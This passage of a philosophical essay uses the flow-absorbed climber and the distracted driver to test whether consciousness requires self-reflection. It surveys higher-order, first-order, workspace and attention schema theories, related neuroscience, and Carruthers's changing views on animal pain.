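| Commuter on his usual road | Low | Low | Often something other than driving |
| Climber in flow | High | Low | The rock and the next move |
| Diner choosing between two favourite dishes | Low | High | The choice |
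| Person escaping from a burning building | High | High | Suffocation and the way out |

All four people in the table are conscious, but of different things, and the two kinds of uncertainty seem to affect what they are conscious of differently. When the outcome matters and is uncertain, people's attention stays on the task. When they do not know what to do, they stop and deliberate, which often brings back thoughts about themselves, as it does for Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues' violinist after a completely wrong note.

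Solms could reply that the climber's vivid experience *is* felt uncertainty, which rises and falls as each hold proves good or bad. This explains well why she enjoys climbing, since on his theory falling uncertainty feels good and every successful move reduces it. It fits less well with Csikszentmihalyi's later remark that people in flow are not happy at the time, because they would have to attend to their feelings to notice any happiness, and they have no attention to spare. If feeling is the basis of all consciousness, it is surprising that people report so little about their feelings in one of their most vivid states. Solms might answer that the feeling is part of how the rock looks and feels to her, but it is hard to see what observation would count against this.

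A computer game could separate uncertainty about which move to make from uncertainty about whether the move will succeed. In one version, an arrow would show players the right move, but they would have to make it so fast that they succeeded only half the time. In another, they would choose between two moves that looked equally good, and either would succeed nine times out of ten. The game would pause at random moments, and players would report whether they had been thinking about the game, whether they had been thinking about themselves, and whether they had noticed a sound played a second earlier. If uncertainty about which move to make brings back only reflection, players choosing between equal moves should think about themselves more often than players following the arrow, but should be no more likely to notice the sound.

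## The distracted driver and the step from unreflective to unconscious

The climber and the commuter are both conscious of something, so step 4 of the argument cannot mean that they lose consciousness altogether. A defender could make the narrower claim that people who stop reflecting on an experience no longer have it consciously. This looks plausible in the commuter's case, since he seems to have steered round parked cars without being aware of them. David Armstrong based a theory of consciousness on the example of such a driver.

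### What Armstrong concluded

Philosophers call the distracted driver the long-distance truck driver. In a passage that Futility Closet (2019) reprints, he "comes to" after many miles and realises that he has been braking and changing gear without being aware of it. Armstrong argues that the driver must have perceived the road, or he would have ended up in a ditch, and that he lacked only an awareness of perceiving it.

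Closer To Truth's *Armstrong's Higher-Order Perception Theory* sets out the three grades of consciousness behind this conclusion. Minimal consciousness is any mental activity, even one faint sensation. Perceptual consciousness is awareness of one's surroundings and body. Introspective consciousness is awareness of one's own perceptions, sensations and thoughts. The driver has the first two but lacks the third.

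Philosophers disagree about what the third grade adds. On one view, it only gives people access to experiences they are already having, so the road looked some way to the driver but he was not aware of his experience. On the other view, which step 4 depends on, it gives an experience its feel, so the road did not look like anything to him.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers took that reading in *Brute Experience* (1989). He describes steering round a double-parked lorry while thinking about something he was writing. A passenger could truthfully say that Carruthers had seen the lorry, but he holds that seeing it felt like nothing. In his second example, he is washing up, absorbed in a Schubert sonata, and fits a glass neatly between two mugs on the rack. He must have seen the mugs, though he was not aware of seeing them.

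Armstrong also thought that introspective awareness helps people coordinate their mental states towards complicated ends, because it lets them keep track of those states. This is close to the theory that consciousness supervises routines, and it connects that theory to the driver. If he really drove for miles without introspective consciousness, he did not need it for driving.

### Other explanations of the missing miles

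The driver may have been conscious of the road and then forgotten it. Carruthers says that he was unaware of the lorry both at the time and later, but his only evidence about the time is his memory. He adds that if someone had asked him about the mugs a moment afterwards, he would have had no answer, but this is a prediction, since nobody asked him.

Checking at the time would not help the driver much, because asking himself whether he is aware of the road makes him aware of it. The psychologist Susan Blackmore points out that people who examine their own consciousness learn only what it is like while they are examining it. James made the same point by comparing this to trying to turn up a gas lamp quickly enough to see the darkness.

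The driver may instead have been conscious of the road without attending to it, as people may be conscious of their left big toe before they think about it. A reader who thinks about the toe now can probably feel it, but it is hard to say whether they already felt it a minute ago, and people give different answers.

The distracted driver may have been conscious of something other than the road. Gallagher and Zahavi describe a driver who spends the journey home going over a wasted day of meetings, a colleague who was wrong about the budget, and a newcomer he might ask out for a drink. He pulls into his driveway unable to say which route he took. This surely happens on many drives, given how often the drivers in Baldwin and colleagues' simulator were thinking of other things. Armstrong could accept this account, since it rules out only the idea that such a driver has no conscious experience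 at all. It leaves open whether he was also dimly conscious of the road.

Patients with brain damage provide clearer examples of perception without awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes D.F., a woman who can see colours and textures but not shapes. Asked which way a slot is turned, she does no better than chance, yet she posts a letter through it almost normally. Forgetting cannot explain this, because she cannot tell which way the slot is turned even while she is looking at it. Perception can therefore guide a movement without the awareness that normally goes with it. But D.F. is only guiding her hand to a slot, while the driver is reading signs and giving way to traffic, so her case does not show that he too perceived without awareness.

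### What each theory implies for the climber and the driver

Theories of consciousness differ on the two cases. The table shows what each theory implies about the climber's view of the next hold and the driver's view of the road.

| Theory | A perception is conscious when | Climber and the hold | Driver and the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner sense | An inner sense scans it | Unconscious, if scanning stops when reflection does | Unconscious |
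| Higher-order thought | The person has a thought, usually an unconscious one, about having it | Conscious | Unconscious |
| First-order | It presents the world to the person in the right way | Conscious | Conscious, on most versions |
| Recurrent processing | Signals loop back within the sensory areas | Conscious | Probably conscious |
| Global workspace | The brain makes it available to many processes at once | Conscious | Mostly unconscious |
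| Attention schema | The brain's model of its own attention includes it | Conscious | Unconscious while his modelled attention is elsewhere |

The first two theories both start from the claim that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. Weisberg (2020), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, defends this as common sense, since we would hesitate to call a state conscious if the person were in no way aware of it. The awareness also has to seem direct. Someone who learns from a trusted friend that they are angry knows about the anger but may still not feel it.

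Armstrong, and later the philosopher William Lycan, modelled this awareness on perception. Just as the eyes scan the surroundings, an inner sense scans what we see, and any perception it misses stays unconscious. The driver sees the road, but his inner sense has stopped scanning what he sees.

The climber's report is a problem for this theory. She says that the rock takes all her attention and that she is not observing herself at all. If people use the inner sense to observe their own experience, hers should be idle, and her perception of the rock should be as unconscious as the driver's perception of the road. Yet she describes the climb as one of the most vivid hours of her life.

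An inner-sense theorist can reply that the scanning goes on without the climber noticing it. Armstrong distinguished careful introspection from a routine inner awareness that he thought accompanies most of waking life, and the climber might lose the first and keep the second. But Carruthers objected that an inner sense able to represent experience in all its detail would have to be nearly as complex as the visual system. The climber would be making heavy use of this second system just when she has no capacity to spare. Lycan has since given up the inner-sense theory and now thinks that attention to a perception is enough to make it conscious. He sees little reason to think that attending means representing one's own mind. On that view, the climber's perception of the rock is conscious because she attends to it closely.

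### Unconscious thoughts about conscious experiences

The philosopher David Rosenthal replaces the inner sense with thoughts. When the climber consciously sees a hold, she also has a thought that she is seeing it, and this thought is normally unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end.

In Rosenthal's theory, a climber in flow sees the hold and has an unconscious thought that she is seeing it. She would introspect only if that thought became conscious too, which would require a further thought about it. She has no such further thought, so she is conscious of the rock without reflecting. The driver lacks even the thought that he is seeing the road, although he has plenty of such thoughts about his thoughts of the meeting.

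Rosenthal therefore rejects step 4 but keeps the view that consciousness depends on a kind of awareness of oneself. But then flow can no longer test the theory, because a climber would not notice the second thought if it were there, and so could not report that it was missing.

Weisberg's defence of the theory is more open to objection because he argues partly from experience. He says that people who reflect on seeing their back yard also find some awareness of themselves as seeing it. He allows that this awareness may fade into the background during absorption, but says it never quite disappears. Sá Pereira's objection to Zahavi also applies here, because climbers' reports fit a faint awareness and no awareness equally well. Weisberg can fall back on Rosenthal's position that higher-order thoughts are inferred to explain consciousness rather than found by looking inward.

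It also seems extravagant to suppose that a climber who sees cracks, lichen, chalk marks and shadows together has a separate thought for each. Defenders reply that people see less detail at once than they believe, and can represent a group of things together. Carruthers's answer was that the thoughts need not occur, and that a perception is conscious if it is available to be thought about. But almost anything the driver sees is available in some sense, because a passenger who shouts "lorry!" can bring it to mind. In 1989 Carruthers therefore required that the perception be apt to cause *spontaneous* thoughts. We can tell whether the driver's view of the lorry meets that test only if we already know how ready he was to think about it.

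### Awareness of the world without awareness of the mind

First-order theorists deny that consciousness requires any representation of one's own mind. The philosopher Fred Dretske supported this view with an example of two patterns of spots, identical except that one has an extra spot. Someone can look carefully at both, see every spot, and not notice a difference. Dretske concluded that this person consciously saw the extra spot without being aware of the experience that made the two viewings differ. Higher-order theorists reply that the person was aware of seeing the spot, but not that it was the difference between the patterns.

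The example settles little, but the theory can explain the climber without further assumptions. Her perception is conscious because it makes her aware of the rock. The driver's perception of the road is conscious for the same reason, though he is unaware that he is having it. First-order theorists then have to explain D.F. and people with blindsight, whose vision also guides their actions. Dretske answers that their visual states lack the fine detail of real perception, and others say that a conscious perception must be able to inform beliefs as well as guide movement. On this second view, it is again uncertain whether the driver's perception is conscious, because that depends on how much information about the road was reaching his beliefs.

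In the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory, activity in the brain's sensory areas can make a perception conscious without the frontal lobes. Visual signals first travel from simpler to more complex areas, and the perception becomes conscious when the more complex areas send signals back. The climber's perception is clearly conscious by this standard, and so is the driver's, unless he is so preoccupied with the meeting that the return signals fail. The philosopher Ned Block reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing experience from access to it. In his view, the driver may experience the red light without being able to use the experience in reasoning or speech. This is possible but hard to check, because researchers usually learn what people experience by asking them.

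According to workspace theories, people are conscious of whatever is in their workspace, whether or not they reflect on it. The next hold fills the climber's workspace, so she is conscious of it. Thoughts about the meeting fill the driver's, so the driver is conscious of the road only now and then, or when a lorry pulls out.

### The brain's model of its own attention

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory compares controlling attention to controlling the body. The brain uses a model of the arm to move it well, and Graziano (2021), in *Understanding consciousness*, argues that it also needs a model of attention to direct attention well. This simplified model leaves out the neurons and depicts attention as something without physical substance that takes hold of things and knows them. People rely on this model when they say that they have a subjective experience of an apple.

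Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, compare the sketch to a map, which is useful even though it shows a city as flat, coloured lines. They argue that workspace theory explains how information becomes available across the brain, and that attention schema theory explains why people believe there is more to consciousness than that. The two theories agree about the climber, as Graziano and colleagues would expect.

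In this theory, attention and awareness usually go together but can separate. A bug at the edge of someone's vision may draw their attention without their being aware of it. Graziano says that in such cases people cannot deliberately hold their attention on the thing, move it strategically or suppress it. On this account, the driver's brain models him as attending to the meeting. Brake lights still draw his attention and set off a practised response, but he cannot deliberately manage his attention to the road until the model includes it. The climber, by contrast, holds and moves her attention with great precision, so her brain must be modelling it well, and she is aware of the rock.

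This theory gives consciousness something like the job of supervising attention. On this view, flow needs a great deal of consciousness, rather than showing that skilled people can do without it. The weak point is that the theory explains why people *claim* to have experiences, and a climber in flow claims nothing, even to herself. Graziano's comparison with the arm suggests an answer, since the brain's model of the arm works whether or not anyone describes their arm. But a model that guides attention without producing any claims is less like the belief in an inner experience that the theory set out to explain.

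### What the prefrontal cortex adds

Some higher-order theorists place the thoughts about experience in the prefrontal cortex, and workspace theorists give that region a large role in broadcasting. If either group is right, and if flow also shut down the frontal lobes generally, as Dietrich proposed, then flow would be a state of reduced consciousness. The scans count against a general shutdown, because lateral frontal activity rose in most studies. Other evidence bears on whether consciousness needs the prefrontal cortex.

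In the largest test, supporters of rival theories agreed on the experiments and predictions beforehand. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared workspace theory with integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system forms a whole that cannot be divided without loss, and locates it mainly at the back of the cortex. The researchers used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people while showing them clearly visible pictures for up to a second and a half.

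Workspace theorists had expected a burst of prefrontal activity both when a picture appeared and when it vanished, because the contents of consciousness changed each time. The second burst was generally missing. Researchers could tell from prefrontal recordings what category a picture belonged to, but not every feature that people could plainly see. Activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory predicts, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony there that the theory also requires.

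Supporters of integrated information theory overstated the results when they took them to mean that the posterior cortex is enough for consciousness, since a method can miss information that is there. But the results, like the evidence from brain damage, do make it riskier to read a drop in prefrontal activity as a drop in consciousness. People still have experiences after a lobotomy, whereas damage to particular visual areas can leave people blind or unable to see motion.

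On the other side, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which people identified shapes equally well under two conditions but reported seeing them less often in one. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex varied with their reports, not their accuracy. In another study, magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging how clearly they had seen something, although they identified it as well as before. These results may concern people's experience or their judgements about it. Flow gives some reason to distinguish the two, because a climber can see the rock vividly without judging how vivid the view is.

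Tallam (2026), in *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge*, turns that separation into a theory. It relies on a distinction from information theory. Two thermometers in the same room carry redundant information, because either one gives the temperature. Now toss two coins and switch on a lamp only if they land differently. One coin alone says nothing about the lamp, and both together settle it, which is one bit of *synergistic* information. Tallam proposes that metacognition is redundant information a system has about itself, which many of its parts could report, and that consciousness is synergistic information:

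Syn(S₁, …, Sₙ → Sₜ₊₁) > 0

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the parts of the system and Sₜ₊₁ is its next state. The system is conscious to the extent that its parts together carry information about its future that no part carries alone. Tallam cites work in which anaesthesia reduced synergy but left redundancy largely intact.

This is a conjecture, as Tallam says, and the separation of metacognition from consciousness follows from the two definitions, so it isn't evidence for them. The condition may also be too easy to meet, since Tallam concedes that a complex thermostat with feedback might show synergy about its own future. Flow is a particular problem because Tallam attributes the waking brain's information about itself to the default mode network, parts of which are less active in flow than in boredom. If consciousness depended on that network, the climber should be less conscious than someone bored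 by easy sums. Tallam could correctly answer that predicting one's own next state is not the same as thinking about oneself, but then the default mode network is the wrong place to look for the information that makes the brain conscious.

Behavioural evidence supports the same point without relying on the formula. Some of Pinet and Nozari's typists pressed backspace after a mistake and then denied having made one, so they had apparently monitored themselves without being aware of it. The climber, by contrast, is aware but makes few judgements about herself.

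### Why flow is the harder case for step 4

The driver can report nothing about the drive, which forgetting, inattention or unconsciousness would explain about equally well. The climber can describe the flake, the grit and the moment her foot held. She did not infer these details afterwards from having survived, whereas the driver has to infer that he stopped at the lights.

The driver also differs from the climber in attention. He has stopped both reflecting on his view of the road and attending to it, so if he was unconscious of it, either lapse could be the reason. The climber has also stopped reflecting, but she attends fully, and her experience of the rock is vivid. So if the driver's experience of the road was faint or missing, inattention is the better explanation.

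The distracted driver's case even counts against step 4. As he rehearses what he should have said in a meeting, he is thinking hard about himself but is barely aware of the road. It would be strange to conclude from him and the climber that consciousness of the task depends on reflection, though two cases cannot establish a law.

Flow is compatible with some theories that link consciousness to awareness of one's own mind. Rosenthal's theory allows the thoughts about one's own mental states to be unconscious. Carruthers requires only that an experience be *available* to reflection, and the climber could stop on a ledge and think about what she has just seen. Flow shows that people can be conscious without reflecting, but not that a creature incapable of reflection would be conscious.

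### Animals, infants and pain

That gap matters for beings who reflect little or not at all. Carruthers argued in 1989 that if some human experiences feel like nothing, then an animal's sensitivity to its surroundings does not show that its experiences feel like anything. On his account, a conscious experience is one available to conscious thinking, which can itself be thought about. Dogs, cats, sheep, pigs and chickens do not think in this way, so he drew the drastic conclusion that all their experiences, including their pains, are like the distracted driver's.

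To show the moral implications, Carruthers imagined a woman called Mary who is never conscious of pain in her legs but screams and grimaces when someone injures them. He argued that a doctor at the scene of an accident should treat the other casualties first, even if Mary is screaming the loudest, because she is not suffering. He thought that animals were in Mary's position and that spending money to relieve their pain was wrong when people needed the money. He presumed that babies' pains were non-conscious too, but held that adults should go on sympathising with them because this affects the people the babies will become.

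The step from seeing to pain is weak, because he admits that no uncontroversial human case of unconscious pain matches the driver. His nearest example is a soldier who jerks his hand off a hot gun barrel in the heat of battle and feels nothing, but he grants that this may be a mere reflex, and the case of Mary is invented. Pain also works by seizing attention, so an animal in pain is a poor match for a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

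The climber is a better comparison for much of what animals do. A cat stalking a bird gives the bird its whole attention, as the climber does the rock. Carruthers could reply that the climber can reflect and the cat cannot, and the example of flow does not refute this. But he would then have to explain why an ability she is not using makes the difference between a vivid experience and none. Weisberg raises this problem for availability theories in general, arguing that if nothing changes in a state or in the person's awareness of it, it is unclear how the state could become conscious.

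*Peter Carruthers and brute experience* (2004) objects that Carruthers leaves his premises about animal pain undefended and shares with Descartes an assumption that begs the question. Other higher-order theorists accept the link between consciousness and higher-order thought but deny that animals lack such thoughts. Rocco Gennaro suggests that these thoughts require only simple concepts, such as that of seeing something. He points to scrub jays, which return alone to move their hidden food if another bird watched them hide it. They seem to be keeping track of what the other bird saw. Carruthers thinks we can nearly always explain such behaviour without supposing that the animal thinks about minds.

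Comstock reverses the comparison between people and animals. If people run most of their daily lives by non-conscious control, as studies of habit and automaticity suggest, then they control themselves much as other mammals do. He concludes that such mammals have rights if human beings do. His argument depends on the broad claim about human control, which the evidence on habits and skilled golfers gives reasons to doubt. Even so, if the example of the distracted driver counts against animals, it also counts against people. Anyone who thinks the driver's unreflective driving was worth less than his conscious thoughts also has to explain what that implies about the hours people spend in that state.

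In a note to the reprint of his 1989 paper, Carruthers says he no longer accepts its theory of consciousness or its claim that non-conscious pains cannot deserve sympathy. He argues in *Sympathy and subjectivity* that the most basic mental harm is having a desire thwarted, not having a feeling. On this view, an animal that wants a pain to stop but cannot stop it is harmed even if the pain feels like nothing. In *Suffering without Subjectivity*, he goes further and argues that such an animal can literally suffer.

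Patients on certain kinds of morphine say that their pain feels the same but no longer bothers them, so a person can feel pain without wishing to be rid of it. Block makes a related objection to higher-order theories. He thinks it would be remarkable if the mere thought that one is in pain had all the awfulness of pain. If the awfulness belongs to the pain itself, a creature that has pains but no thoughts about them may have the part of pain that matters morally.

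The change of view did not commit Carruthers to animal rights. In a separate essay, *The Animals Issue*, he argues that animals have no moral standing and make no direct claims on people, while human infants and senile old people do. He allows that cruelty to an animal can still deserve criticism, but not because it violates the animal's rights. So his verdict on the moral standing of animals no longer has to rest on the driver. Even if steering round the lorry felt like nothing, the driver wanted not to hit it, and on the later view that want would still matter.
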